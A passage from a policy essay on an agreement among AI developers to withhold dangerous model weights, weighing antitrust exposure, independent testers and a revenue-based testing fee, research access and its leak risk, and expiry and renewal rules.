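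But the stricter version would keep a useful model from everyone, including people who need it to fix security flaws. It would also weaken the members' best antitrust defense, that they still sell hosted access. An agreement that treats open and closed developers more equally is therefore more likely to be an illegal limit on output, unless Congress exempts it.

If outsiders controlled the tests, closed developers could not adjust them to exclude a rival. Karpf doubts that evaluators can stay independent if they work inside a company and earn a fifth as much as its employees, because they will eventually apply for jobs there. Competitive salaries would be the main cost, about $50 million a year for the team of 50 that Thomas proposes.

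A fee based on revenue would meet Miller's objection that only rich companies could afford testing. If the fee were 0.05%, a start-up with $2 million in revenue would pay $1,000 a year, and a company with $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate in August, would pay $32.5 million. The testers would also have to be independent of the companies that pay most of the fees. A government body could appoint them, though this would expose the tests to political pressure and might create the queues that Sacks fears.

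Research access would let academics and small security firms study withheld models. Someone other than the developer should choose who gets it, to avoid the favoritism that Singh describes. The main drawback is the risk of leaks. If 50 laboratories each held a copy of the weights and had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 39%. Researchers could instead work on the developer's own computers, which is safer but lets the developer watch or interrupt their work. Neither arrangement would lower prices for ordinary customers.

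An end date would limit how long members could profit from a threshold that had stopped being useful. But members would be tempted to defect as the date approached, and the day after the agreement expired they could publish everything they had withheld, whether or not the world's defenses had improved. Renewal could require the consent of most of the members that regularly publish weights. These companies lose the most under the agreement, so their consent would be good evidence that the danger was real. But they might vote against renewal for commercial reasons while the danger remained.
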